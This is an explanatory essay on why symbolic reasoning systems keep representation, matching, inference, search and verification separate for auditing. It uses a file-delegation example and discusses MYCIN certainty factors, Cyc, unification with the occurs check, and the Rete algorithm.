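# Auditable symbolic reasoning: why representation, inference, search and verification are kept apart

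## What a symbolic reasoning system does, and what an auditor asks of it

A symbolic reasoning system is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. Examples include theorem provers, which look for proofs in mathematics and logic, and the expert systems of the 1970s, which gave advice in fields such as medicine. The statements and rules are data that a person can read and another program can process. A payroll program also follows rules, such as those for tax bands, but its programmers have usually written them into the code, so anyone who wants to know which rule produced a figure has to read the code.

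A proposition is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false under a given reading of its symbols. The knowledge base is the store of facts and rules from which a system reasons, kept apart from the program that uses them. An inference rule is a pattern that specifies which conclusion the system may draw from which premises. A rule or a system is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a system is complete if it can derive every conclusion that follows from its premises. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a program that never concludes anything is sound but incomplete, while one that concludes everything is complete but unsound. An auditor checking a "yes" answer cares mainly about soundness, but completeness matters when the system answers "no" or gives no answer.

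### An example: who may open the file

Suppose a company lets the owner of a file pass the right to open it on to colleagues, who may pass it on in turn. The knowledge base holds five facts and two rules:

- F1: owner(ana)
- F2: delegates(ana,ben)
- F3: delegates(ben,cy)
- F4: delegates(cy,ben)
- F5: delegates(dan,cy)
- R1: owner(x) gives authorised(x)
- R2: authorised(x) and delegates(x,y) give authorised(y)

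F2 means "Ana delegates her access to Ben". The variables x and y can stand for anyone, so R2 is the policy that anyone who receives a delegation from an authorised person is authorised. The proposition that the system has to establish, called the goal, is authorised(cy).

Three steps lead to it, and each needs a substitution, which records the value each variable in a rule takes when the system applies the rule to particular facts.

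| Step | Premises | Rule | Substitution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | R1 | x = ana | authorised(ana) |
| 2 | step 1, F2 | R2 | x = ana, y = ben | authorised(ben) |
| 3 | step 2, F3 | R2 | x = ben, y = cy | authorised(cy) |

R1 and R2 are stored in the knowledge base and concern only this company. A single inference rule justifies all three steps, and it would work equally well for geometry. When propositions fit the conditions of a stored rule under some substitution, it allows us to conclude what the stored rule gives under that same substitution. The core of this inference rule is called modus ponens.

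The table is a derivation, which contains only the steps that support the conclusion, each with its premises, rule and substitution. F4 and F5 do not appear because Cy's delegation to Ben leads back to someone who already has access, and Dan's delegation to Cy has no effect, since nothing makes Dan authorised. The conclusion therefore still holds if Dan never signed anything, but not if Ana withdraws her delegation to Ben, because there is no other route to Cy.

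Suppose instead that a program returns "yes" without a derivation, and that its programmer forgot half of R2 and wrote that anybody who receives a delegation from anybody is authorised. The program correctly returns "yes" for Cy and is also correct about Ana, Ben and Dan, so a tester who tried all four names would find no fault. The mistake shows only when the facts change. If Ana withdraws F2, the program still treats Ben and Cy as authorised, although their only remaining delegations come from each other and Dan. A derivation would have exposed the mistake at the first query, because the step that ends in authorised(cy) would have lacked the premise authorised(ben).

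### Six jobs

Getting from a company's paperwork to an accepted answer takes six jobs. A single program can do them all with no clear divisions between them. Separating the jobs gives each one its own part of the system, with a defined input and output, so an auditor can ask a question at each boundary.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | A question for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent | What people know about the domain, here a register of owners and delegations | Propositions and rules in a formal language | Does F2 mean what the register meant? |
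| Match | A rule and the propositions held so far | Every substitution under which the rule's conditions fit those propositions | Did the rule really fit these facts? |
| Infer | A rule, the premises that fit it, and the substitution | One new proposition | Does the conclusion follow? |
| Select | The inferences now possible | The one to try next | Where did the system look, and what did it skip? |
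| Verify | The goal and the derivation on offer | Acceptance or rejection | Is this the proposition that the user wanted, and does each step hold? |
| Log | Events from the other five jobs | A record of the run | Can an outsider reconstruct the result? |

Matching and inference are easy to confuse, but only inference adds to what the system holds. At the start, matching finds one fit, R1 with x = ana. R2 has no fit yet because the system holds no proposition of the form authorised(x). Inference uses the R1 fit to produce authorised(ana), after which R2 fits F2.

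Selection hardly matters when this system works forward from its facts, since only one inference at each point yields anything new. When it works backward from the goal, it has to choose between the facts F3 and F5, either of which could make Cy authorised. If it picks F5 first, it has to establish authorised(dan), finds nothing that could support it, and returns to F3. It then needs authorised(ben) and has to choose between F2 and F4, and F4 leads back to the question about Cy. The policy for making these choices is the search strategy. All these attempts belong in the run log, which is the full record of what a system tried, including dead ends. The derivation has the same three steps whichever way the search went.

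Verification includes the goal test, which checks that the system has derived exactly what the user asked for. The proposition authorised(ben) follows from the facts but fails this test. A separate program, called a checker, can also recheck the steps. It can be small because it does not search for proofs. It requires a certificate, which is a derivation or other evidence in a form that a program can check.

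### What counts as an audit

An audit of such a system lets someone who neither built nor ran it establish what it concluded, from which premises and by which steps, and whether the rules allowed those steps. The auditor cannot rely on the developer's assurances, or on the system's own account of itself except where an outsider can check it. An audit does not establish whether the premises are true or the rules are sensible. In the example, it can establish that Cy's access rests on F1, F2 and F3, but the auditor would need the company's records to check whether Ana owns the file, and it is up to the company's managers to decide whether R2 is a good policy.

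Recent papers on language models, programs that produce text after training on large amounts of it, use the word "audit" for different things. In *LogicTrack* (2026), the "audit log" stores the result of a formal check for every step of a model's reasoning, along with a judge's assessment of whether the step's explanation is grounded. The system converts these entries into a reward that guides its search, so the log is at least as useful to the system as to any reader. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) uses "architectural auditing" to mean finding which of eight stages, from assigning a theorem to achieving the goal, a failure belongs to, which is closer to a developer's diagnosis than to an outsider's examination.

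*SCOPE* (2026) describes the system closest to the definition above, a theorem prover that uses a language model as its planner. For each problem, the system saves to disk the chain of operators the model chose, the arguments of each step, the certificate the engine returned, the proof text, and a reviewing program's verdict with its reason. The paper claims that a third party can re-verify every stage without relying on the model's output about itself. This is still the developers' claim about their own system, and the real test is whether an outsider can re-verify the stages.

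### From the Logic Theorist to expert systems

The idea of building the parts separately took shape over about twenty years. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) described a system, soon known as the Logic Theorist, that could discover proofs in symbolic logic. It relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. According to its abstract, the paper specifies the system in a formal language suitable for coding but does not cover its implementation on a computer.

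The Logic Theorist's heuristics were closely tied to symbolic logic, as Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) acknowledged in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*. With their new program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), they tried to separate the heuristics from the subject. GPS treats a problem as a set of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are the permitted rules of inference. GPS compares the current object with the goal object, finds a difference, looks up an operator that affects that kind of difference, and tries to apply it. Everything specific to a subject is supplied as a separate set of definitions. The paper works through a problem in logic and then, with the same heuristics but different definitions, the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1. Newell, Shaw and Simon called the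 program "general" because of this "factorization of problem-solving heuristics from subject matter".

Their logic example also shows how much a derivation and a run log can differ. GPS must turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q), "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P)·R, "Q or P, and R". The derivation applies operators three times, to swap the two halves, rewrite the "if" as an "or", and swap P and Q. The trace of goals and subgoals has sixteen entries, including a goal that GPS rejected because it was no easier than the goal it was meant to help achieve. The trace for the trigonometric identity has thirty-three. Even these traces make the search look more direct than it was, since Newell, Shaw and Simon regretted that lack of space had made them concentrate on the correct path and leave out much of the trial and error.

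Expert systems kept the division but relied more on knowledge of the subject. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by MYCIN's builders, identifies DENDRAL as the first AI program to put specialised knowledge ahead of general methods. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules. MYCIN grew out of it at Stanford in the 1970s, to advise physicians on antibiotics. Its builders describe two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine that applies it. They chose Lisp in part because it made this separation easy, and they say that no earlier AI program had kept so much domain knowledge so clearly separate from its inference procedures.

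Two physicians on the project, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, preferred rules to the network of concepts the team had first considered, because they could understand and criticise the lines of reasoning that chains of rules produced. This is early evidence in favour of readable rules, though it comes from collaborators who had supplied the medical knowledge. MYCIN's rules were weaker than R2. They had the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence that C is true", and many recorded clinical judgement. An auditor could confirm that such a rule applied to a patient, but whether the evidence was good enough remained a medical question.

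The engine itself could be divided further, because what follows from the rules is separate from the order in which the system explores them. MYCIN mostly worked backward from a goal, but its builders point out that forward and backward chaining establish the validity of an argument in the same way, even though the system behaves quite differently under each. The logician Robert Kowalski expressed this separation as "Algorithm = Logic + Control".

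### Four arguments for separation

An auditor can check each step locally. To check step 3 of the example, the auditor substitutes ben for x and cy for y in R2 and sees whether the two resulting conditions are available. One is F3, and the other is the conclusion of step 2. The auditor doesn't need to know how many dead ends came before or why the system chose this step. If every step passes and the inference rule is sound, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. *LogicTrack* applies this idea to text from a language model. Its format requires the model to split each step into a context, an explanation and a conclusion. The system then translates the step into logic and checks whether the conclusion follows. A conclusion becomes available to later steps only if it passes. Any error in the translation carries over into the check.

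Another claim is that errors in search cannot make a false conclusion acceptable. GPS's planning method is an early example. It strips an expression of some detail, solves the simpler problem, and uses that solution as a plan for the original one. In the paper's example, the first plan looked right in the simplified setting but could not be carried out on the full expressions, and a second plan worked. The bad plan wasted time, which Newell, Shaw and Simon count against the method, but it could not produce a false theorem because GPS still had to apply permitted operators to the real expressions at every step. A careless search can still miss a conclusion that does follow. In the delegation example, a backward search that always tries F4 before F2 and doesn't record where it has been will circle between Ben and Cy forever.

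Separation should also let an investigator trace a fault to one part and replace that part. A wrong answer about Cy might come from a mistaken entry in the register, a bad match, a misapplied rule or a misread goal, and each shows up at a different boundary. *SCOPE* reports that all 101 of its system's errors occurred at the final step of the chain, and that the model had assigned its wrong choice a probability of 0.9 or more in 55 of them. A count of wrong answers alone would have revealed neither fact. MYCIN provides an early example of replacement. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes EMYCIN ("Essential MYCIN"), which is the same program without its medical knowledge, ready for a knowledge base on another subject.

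The last argument for keeping the parts separate is that auditors want to know different things. A compliance officer who doubts that Ana owns the file needs the knowledge base and the register behind it. A colleague who doubts step 3 needs the derivation and R2. Someone who wants to know whether the system ever considered Dan's delegation needs the run log, because the derivation doesn't show this. Someone who complains that the answer took an hour needs to look at the search strategy. If a program fuses the six jobs, each of these people has to understand the whole program.

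Critics can reply that separation takes extra time and memory, that parts which look independent may depend on each other in hidden ways, that the checker may itself contain mistakes, and that the records may be unreadable. MYCIN had such hidden dependencies. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that its rules left much of their structure, strategy and medical justification implicit, and that making this knowledge explicit made the system easier to understand and modify.

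## Representing propositions apart from the program that uses them

A representation is declarative if it consists of sentences whose meaning someone can state without running the program. R2, the delegation policy from the example, is such a sentence. Its meaning is the same whether the system works forward, works backward or never runs. Knowledge is procedural if it exists only as instructions to the machine, as tax bands usually do in a payroll program.

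Suppose a programmer writes the delegation policy as a procedure. The program puts the owner on a list, then reads the register of delegations once from top to bottom. Whenever the giver of a delegation is already on the list, it adds the recipient. With the entries in the order F2, F3, F4, F5, it adds Ben and then Cy, which is correct. If a clerk re-sorts the register so that F3 comes before F2, the program reaches Ben's delegation to Cy before Ben is on the list, skips it, and wrongly refuses Cy. The policy and the facts are the same, but the result depends on the order of the entries, even though the code contains no explicit rule about order. R1 and R2 lead to the same conclusions whatever order the entries are in.

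*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would instruct mainly in declarative sentences. McCarthy granted that imperatives have advantages: a machine carries them out faster, because the procedure is already laid out, and they assume no previous knowledge in the machine. But the meaning of declarative sentences depends much less on their order, and their effect depends less on the state the system is already in, so the instructor needs to know less about that state. An auditor who did not build the system is in much the same position as the instructor McCarthy had in mind.

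An auditor can show R2 to the manager responsible for the policy and ask whether it is right, without needing a programmer to explain it. If the manager objects that only owners should be able to delegate, the auditor can replace the condition authorised(x) with owner(x) and work out on paper that Ben keeps his access and Cy loses it. When the company revises its policy, the auditor can compare the two files to see which sentences changed. Comparing two versions of the procedure also shows which lines changed, but the auditor then has to work out how those lines interact with the rest of the code. None of this establishes that a formal sentence expresses what the company meant.

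### What a system knows and how it finds answers

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) divides intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world in a form that lets solutions to problems follow from the facts expressed in it. The heuristic part is the mechanism that uses this information to solve the problem and decide what to do. On their account, a program has adequate information for a problem if that information logically implies that a certain strategy will solve it. Such a program can still fail if it cannot find the strategy or prove that it works.

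McCarthy and Hayes illustrated the epistemological part on its own with an imaginary "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". The experimenter presents proof steps, and the program checks them and acts once they establish that it should. This is an early description of a proof checker, which needs facts and inference rules but no strategy for finding proofs. In a later lecture, McCarthy explicitly placed the rules that permit legitimate conclusions on the epistemological side and the problems of search on the heuristic side.

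McCarthy and Hayes admitted that the two parts interact. The choice of representation can decide how hard the search is. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) gives an example from earlier work, in which the task is to show that dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. A program that represents all the ways of laying down dominoes faces an enormous search. One that represents only the numbers of black and white squares can settle the problem at once, because opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, while every domino covers one of each. Both representations are accurate, so an auditor who checked only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

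Newell's main proposal was that an observer can describe a system at a "knowledge level", which lies above the "symbol level" of its data structures and programs. The observer ascribes knowledge and goals to the system and predicts its behaviour by the principle of rationality: if the system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The prediction does not depend on how the system stores or processes what it knows. On this view, even a set of logical sentences belongs to the symbol level, because the sentences are one possible representation of the knowledge, and the knowledge itself is everything that follows from them.

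By this standard, a system that holds F1 to F5 and the two rules knows that Cy is authorised before anyone asks. If a backward search loops forever between Ben and Cy, the sentences need no correction. Newell accepted that people cannot know everything that follows from an arbitrary set of axioms, and he called the knowledge level a "radically incomplete" way of predicting behaviour. An audit of the sentences can therefore establish what a system may conclude, but not which of those conclusions it will reach in the time available.

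### Cyc's two levels

Designers have repeatedly moved away from declarative sentences because inference was slow. Newell recounts how Alan Robinson's 1965 resolution method, a uniform way of proving theorems in first-order logic, raised hopes of a general-purpose reasoning engine. Within about five years it was clear that the method was not powerful enough to prove theorems that people find hard, or for other tasks such as planning a robot's actions. Under the slogan "uniform procedures will not work", researchers turned to new programming languages, such as Planner, that combined goals, search and pattern matching. Some also concluded that logic itself was bad for AI, although the experience had shown only that one way of searching for proofs was too slow.

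Cyc, a project that has spent four decades writing down common-sense knowledge by hand, keeps that knowledge as logical sentences and adds forms that are faster to reason with. Lenat, who led the project, and Marcus report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that the knowledge base contains tens of millions of assertions, which took about 2,000 person-years to produce. Each assertion is a sentence in CycL, a logical language that can express statements about other statements and about people's beliefs and plans. They call this the Epistemological Level. A general theorem prover could in principle work on it, but far too slowly to be useful. Cyc therefore also has a Heuristic Level, with specialised reasoners that may keep their own redundant copies of the knowledge in other forms. The number of these reasoners grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023.

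One of these reasoners deals with transitive relations, such as being physically located in something. To establish from the CycL sentences that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links between locations. This reasoner stores in advance every pair that such chains connect, so it can look up the answer in one step. Another reasoner uses a special notation to balance chemical equations. For each problem, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of resources.

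Cyc originally used its general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that the team quietly switched it off about a decade earlier, after noticing that more than a million consecutive queries that called on it had timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Every answer now comes from the specialised reasoners, so reading the CycL sentences is informative to an auditor only if those reasoners are faithful to them.

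In the delegation example, suppose the system stores a table of everyone who is authorised (Ana, Ben and Cy) and answers queries from it. Ana then withdraws F2 and the knowledge base drops it, but nobody rebuilds the table. An auditor who reads the remaining facts and rules will find them correct and conclude that Ben and Cy have lost their access, although both can still open the file.

Ruling this out requires every positive answer from the fast form to follow from the sentences currently in the knowledge base. If the system also reports that something does *not* follow, as the table does for Dan, the fast form must contain everything in its area that follows. *Abstract Modular Systems and Solvers* (Lierler and Truszczynski, 2013) provides a way to state such requirements exactly. It describes a reasoning mechanism as a graph whose arrows show what the mechanism may infer from what it already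 holds, and defines the mechanism's models as the assignments of true and false that it finally accepts. An arrow is sound if what it adds is true in every model that agrees with what the mechanism already holds.

The smallest example has a single proposition, a, and three mechanisms. All three have the same model, in which a is true, but one of them allows "not a" to be inferred from nothing. Mechanisms can therefore have the same meaning even if some of their steps are not legitimate. In another example, a mechanism that applies only rules whose conditions it has already met takes only sound steps, but it fails to exclude a case that the original rules exclude. A faster form can thus be unsuitable for auditing either because it takes steps that the sentences do not support or because it misses some of their consequences.

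A proof that a reasoner meets both requirements, including after every update, would remove the need to check each answer. Without one, the reasoner can return evidence with each answer. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc produces a complete, auditable trace of each argument, with the source of every fact and rule it used. If the trace for Austin lists the CycL links all the way to the Milky Way, an auditor can check them without trusting the stored table. If it cites only the table, the auditor must still trust the reasoner. Negative answers are harder to check because there is no chain of links to list. Outsiders also have difficulty testing the claim about traces. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as a closed, proprietary system and suggests that this may be why its approach has not spread through AI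 research.

### Rules that look separate and are not

Most of Cyc's sentences are true only by default. For example, parents generally love their children, but some don't. Lenat and Marcus say that the reasoning is sound but the result is a strong argument, not a theorem. If an argument rests on ten independent premises that each hold in 95% of cases, all ten hold together in about 60% of cases. The main objection to auditing uncertain rules one at a time is that they usually aren't independent.

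In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1980s paper that went online in 2013, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) distinguish two senses in which people had called rules modular. Rules are syntactically modular if the system still runs after an engineer adds or deletes one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if adding or deleting one does not affect whether the others are valid. An auditor who approves rules one by one relies on semantic modularity, but a tidy rule file shows only syntactic modularity.

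Heckerman and Horvitz took their main example from MYCIN, which attached a certainty factor between −1 and 1 to each rule. The factor measures how much the rule's evidence increases (positive) or decreases (negative) belief in the conclusion, not the overall degree of belief in it. When two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, their combined factor is a + b − ab. This equals a + b(1 − a), so the second rule closes a fraction b of the gap between a and 1.

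Suppose a nurse writes on a chart that a patient has a fever, and a clerk copies the entry into the admission summary. One rule supports the conclusion that the patient has an infection, with a factor of 0.6, if the chart records a fever, and another does the same if the summary records one. Either rule would be reasonable for a patient who had only that document. When both apply, the system calculates 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84, although the only evidence is the nurse's entry. A third copy with its own rule would raise the factor to 0.936.

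Probability theory shows where the mistake enters. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Heckerman and Horvitz report that any measure meeting the requirements MYCIN's designers had set for certainty factors has to be a rescaled likelihood ratio. For a ratio λ of at least 1, one rescaling that fits MYCIN's method is

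CF = (λ − 1)/λ.

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. Two independent pieces of evidence have a joint ratio of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, and (6.25 − 1)/6.25 = 0.84, which matches MYCIN's result. But the copied entry is not independent. Once the doctor has seen the chart, the summary will record a fever whether or not the patient has an infection, so its ratio is 1 and its factor is 0. The correct combined factor is therefore still 0.6. It should raise a 50% belief in infection to about 71%, whereas 0.84 would raise it to about 86%.

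An auditor who examined each of these rules separately would approve both, and the formula is correct for independent evidence. The fault lies in an unstated assumption about how the two rules are related. Heckerman and Horvitz write the assumption as

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅),

where H is the hypothesis, E the evidence in the rule, e whatever else the system already knows, and ∅ stands for knowing nothing else. In other words, a piece of evidence must change belief by the same amount whatever came before it. When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, this holds if and only if they are independent of each other given that the hypothesis is true, and also given that it is false.

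One easily overlooked requirement is that pieces of evidence be independent when the hypothesis is false. In one of their examples, someone holds one of three equally likely urns. The first contains equal numbers of white and black balls, the second only white ones and the third only black ones. The person draws balls and puts each one back. A black ball on the first draw has a certainty factor of 0 for the first urn, because black is just as likely if the person holds one of the other two. But if a white ball came first, it ruled out the all-black urn, so a black ball then proves that the urn is the mixed one and has a certainty factor of 1. The factor changes because "not the first urn" covers two different possibilities, and earlier draws change their relative probabilities. The same difficulty should be expected in medicine, where doctors usually have more than two possible diagnoses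 to consider.

Problems also arise when one piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses. Heckerman and Horvitz borrow a story in which Mr Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is sounding. The alarm suggests a burglary, but an earthquake could also have set it off. On his way home, he hears a radio report of an earthquake. The alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary, so no fixed number on the rule "if alarm, then burglary" can be right both before and after the report.

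### When an auditor can read one rule at a time

Rules without exceptions are much easier to audit. Heckerman and Horvitz give the example that parallel lines do not intersect, which remains valid whatever other rules are added, unless they contradict it outright. R2 also has no exceptions, so an auditor can approve it by itself, although its consequences still depend on which delegations are in the register.

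This does not extend to rules that draw a conclusion from the absence of something. Lierler and Truszczynski use a small logic program in which b holds if a does not. Whether this rule produces b depends on whether other rules establish a. Cyc contains a useful rule of this form. Instead of stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for around a hundred million pairs of living things, the team added one rule to the standard biological classification. Under this rule, Cyc assumes that two groups have no members in common if neither falls under the other. If someone had left out the link that places moose in the deer family, Cyc would conclude that no moose is a deer. An auditor who finds the rule reasonable therefore still has to know that the classification is complete before approving it.

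Uncertain rules have to meet stricter conditions. Each piece of evidence must be independent of the others whether the hypothesis is true or false, which in practice limits the system to two competing hypotheses. Evidence can bear on more than one hypothesis only if no other rules bear on those hypotheses. Heckerman and Horvitz find it hard to imagine a real field that meets all these conditions. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of MYCIN's builders, had already acknowledged that many of its rules lacked this independence.

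A simple fix is to write the dependency into a rule. For the patient with a fever, one rule could assign 0.6 if the chart or the summary records the fever, however many copies exist. This works when the person writing the rule knows about the copying, but it becomes laborious when many pieces of evidence are related.

Heckerman and Horvitz recommend influence diagrams, a probabilistic method closely related to Bayesian networks. In the upper level, each proposition is a circle, and arrows connect propositions that directly affect each other. The lower level gives each proposition's probabilities for every combination of values of the propositions that point to it. For the patient, an arrow would run from infection to the chart entry and another from the chart entry to the summary. Someone who has read the chart then learns nothing more about the infection from the summary, which removes the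 double counting. For Mr Holmes, arrows run from both burglary and earthquake to the alarm, and the alarm has a separate probability for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake.

These diagrams keep a weaker form of modularity. Later in the story, Mr Holmes remembers that it is the first of April and that he played a trick on his neighbour a year earlier. The diagram gains a circle for an April Fools' joke, with an arrow to the phone call. Only the probabilities for the phone call need to change, so an auditor who has approved the rest does not need to check it again.

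The drawback is that each proposition can require many numbers. A proposition with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, although Heckerman and Horvitz point to a method that can often calculate these from simpler ones. An auditor also has to read each proposition together with everything that has an arrow into it, and pay attention to missing arrows. The diagram for Mr Holmes has no arrow from burglary to the phone call, so it assumes that a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. That assumption would be wrong if he suspected that his neighbour was the thief.

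## Matching patterns and applying inference rules

An auditor who has approved R2 still needs to know that the system applied it properly. The code for matching is often fast and complicated, while drawing the conclusion takes very little code. If the system records its substitutions, an auditor can check each step without studying the matching code.

### One-way matching and unification

In one-way matching, only the pattern contains variables. The matcher compares the pattern with a fact position by position. Any constant in the pattern must also appear at the same position in the fact. A variable that has no value yet takes the value at its position in the fact and must keep it for the rest of the rule. For R2, the matcher might begin by comparing authorised(x) with authorised(ana), which gives x = ana. It then looks for a fact of the form delegates(ana,y). F2 matches, with y = ben, but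 F5 does not because its first argument is dan.

This is enough for a system that works forward from facts without variables. In a backward search, the goal may contain variables too. Suppose everyone at the company automatically delegates to their deputy, so the knowledge base also contains delegates(z,deputy(z)), where deputy(z) stands for z's deputy. The question of who Ana delegates to becomes the goal delegates(ana,w). To answer it, the system needs unification, which looks for a substitution that makes two expressions identical when either may contain variables. Robinson's resolution method included an algorithm for this.

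Drabent (2022), in *A note on occur-check (extended report)*, sets out a later algorithm by Martelli and Montanari. It starts from an equation between the two expressions and applies these actions, in any order, until none of them is possible:

1. If both sides have the same outer symbol, replace the equation with one equation for each pair of arguments.
2. If the outer symbols differ, stop and report failure. (A constant counts as a symbol without arguments.)
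3. If both sides are the same variable, delete the equation.
4. If only the right side is a variable, swap the sides.
5. If the left side is a variable that does not occur in the right side, replace that variable with the right side in all the other equations.
6. If the left side is a variable that occurs inside a larger expression on the right, stop and report failure.

For the question about Ana, the equation is delegates(z,deputy(z)) = delegates(ana,w). Action 1 splits it into z = ana and deputy(z) = w. Action 5 replaces z with ana in the second equation, giving deputy(ana) = w, and action 4 swaps its sides. The resulting equations, z = ana and w = deputy(ana), are the substitution, and the answer is Ana's deputy.

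The unification algorithm returns a most general unifier: every other substitution that makes the expressions identical is a special case of it. For example, it unifies delegates(x,y) with delegates(ana,v) by setting x = ana and y = v. Setting both y and v to ben would also work, but it would rule out other recipients unnecessarily. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) points out that this kind of unification gives only one answer, apart from the names of the variables. One-way matching is the special case in which only one side's variables receive values.

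### What the occurs check prevents

Action 6 is known as the occurs check. Suppose someone asks whether anybody delegates to themselves, which gives the goal delegates(w,w). Unifying it with delegates(z,deputy(z)) gives z = w and deputy(z) = w, and then w = deputy(w). The algorithm stops and reports failure. The failure is correct because the knowledge base does not imply that anyone is their own deputy.

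A program without action 6 accepts w = deputy(w) and answers "yes". But w would then have to be the deputy of the deputy of the deputy, and so on without end. If nobody at the company is their own deputy, the program has drawn a false conclusion from a true premise. *Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms* (2025) explains that the check is needed in general because no substitution can make an expression identical to a proper part of itself unless infinite expressions are allowed.

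According to *Soundness, Idempotence and Commutativity of Set-Sharing*, the occurs check takes a lot of computation, and the vast majority of implementations of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, omit it. The language standard does offer a separate operation that includes the check. *Logic + control* (2011) warns that without it, Prolog may return results that are not answers of the program according to the theory.

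Drabent says that this usually causes no trouble in practice, but that programmers' confidence in it often has no theoretical justification. It is guaranteed to be safe whenever the two expressions share no variables and at least one of them contains no variable twice. F1 to F5 always meet this condition because they contain no variables. The question about self-delegation fails it because z occurs twice in one expression and w twice in the other.

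Drabent also shows that earlier conditions were stricter than necessary. For example, given the expressions p(a,f(x),x) and p(b,y,y), the algorithm fails either because a and b differ or because of the occurs check, depending on the order of its actions. A program without the check still fails because a and b differ, which is the right result. The check can be left out safely if at least one order of actions avoids action 6.

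### How Rete avoids repeated work

Matching takes much more computation when rules have several conditions, because the matcher must find combinations of facts that satisfy them together. With F facts and P conditions, there are up to F^P combinations to try, so a thousand facts and three conditions give up to a billion. *The Rete Algorithm*, a page from the manual of the rule engine Jess, estimates a simple matcher's work at about R × F^P for R rules with P conditions each. A simple matcher also repeats this work every time the facts change.

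Production systems consist of if-then rules and run in a cycle of finding the rules whose conditions fit the facts, selecting one, and carrying out its actions. Forgy (1982), in *Rete*, reports that some of these systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on the first step, matching. Each cycle usually changes only a few facts, so most of the earlier matches still hold, and Forgy's Rete algorithm stores them.

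Before the run, a compiler turns the conditions of all the rules into a network. For R2, one node lets through only propositions of the form authorised(x), and another lets through only delegations. Both lead to a join node, which keeps a list of everything that has arrived from each side and tests whether the authorised person also made the delegation.

The join node first receives and stores F2 to F5. When R1 produces authorised(ana), the node compares it with these four delegations and finds that F2 matches, so R2 applies with x = ana and y = ben. Authorised(ben) and authorised(cy) later take four comparisons each, for a total of 12. A matcher that started afresh on each cycle and tried every pair of propositions would examine 25, 36, 49 and 64 pairs, a total of 174. Even if it considered only pairs of the right form, it would examine 24, because it would repeat its earlier comparisons.

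*Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) explains that rules that begin with the same conditions also share nodes. If the company adds a rule requiring a review for authorised people who delegate to a contractor, the network can extend the pairs already stored for R2.

When Ana withdraws F2, a deletion message passes through the same nodes and removes the stored matches that depended on it. But if the system has already concluded authorised(ben), Rete does not withdraw that conclusion, because the network only identifies which rules currently match. Ben will keep his access unless the designers add a separate way to withdraw conclusions.

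Rete avoids repeated work, but Forgy's analysis shows that in the worst case the number of stored partial matches can still grow as W^C, where W is the number of facts and C is the number of conditions in a rule. This can happen when the conditions have no variables in common, because every combination of facts that match them individually then fits. Forgy recommends the algorithm only if a compiler can analyse the patterns in advance, the facts contain no variables, and the facts change relatively slowly.

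### Replaying a recorded substitution

An auditor can check an answer without understanding this network. A checker can replay each step by applying the recorded substitution to the rule's conditions and comparing the results with the recorded premises.

Suppose a programming error removes the test from R2's join node. The matcher then pairs authorised(ana) with F5, Dan's delegation to Cy. It has bound x to both ana and dan, and the system concludes authorised(cy). The answer happens to be correct, so testing it would not reveal the error. Replaying the step does, whichever values the system wrote down:

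| Recorded substitution | R2's conditions after replay | Why the checker rejects the step |
|---|---|---|
| x = ana, x = dan, y = cy | None | x has two values |
| x = ana, y = cy | authorised(ana), delegates(ana,cy) | F5 is delegates(dan,cy) |
| x = dan, y = cy | authorised(dan), delegates(dan,cy) | The recorded premise is authorised(ana) |

The replay takes two comparisons and a check that F5 is in the knowledge base, however many facts there are. The checker needs no network and does not search. It also catches the self-delegation error without its own occurs check, because the two propositions will still differ after the substitution, whatever finite expression the record gives for w.

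For R2, the checker could work out the substitution itself, because the premises determine x and y. This is not always possible. The theorem prover Isabelle uses higher-order unification, in which variables can stand for functions. Paulson and colleagues give the example of unifying F(3) with 3 + 3, which has four solutions, since F(n) can be n + n, n + 3, 3 + n or 3 + 3. The conclusion can depend on which solution the system chose, so the record should include the substitution.

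Replay cannot reveal a match that the matcher missed, and methods for speeding up Rete can cause such misses. Doorenbos studied seven systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules, and found that Rete's matching time grew in proportion to the number of rules. Much of the work was useless because new items kept reaching join nodes whose other input was empty, so there was nothing to compare them with. His solution disconnects a join node from one input while the other is empty. If both inputs are empty and both are disconnected, the node never receives anything again and its rule stops firing, so his algorithm always leaves one of them connected.

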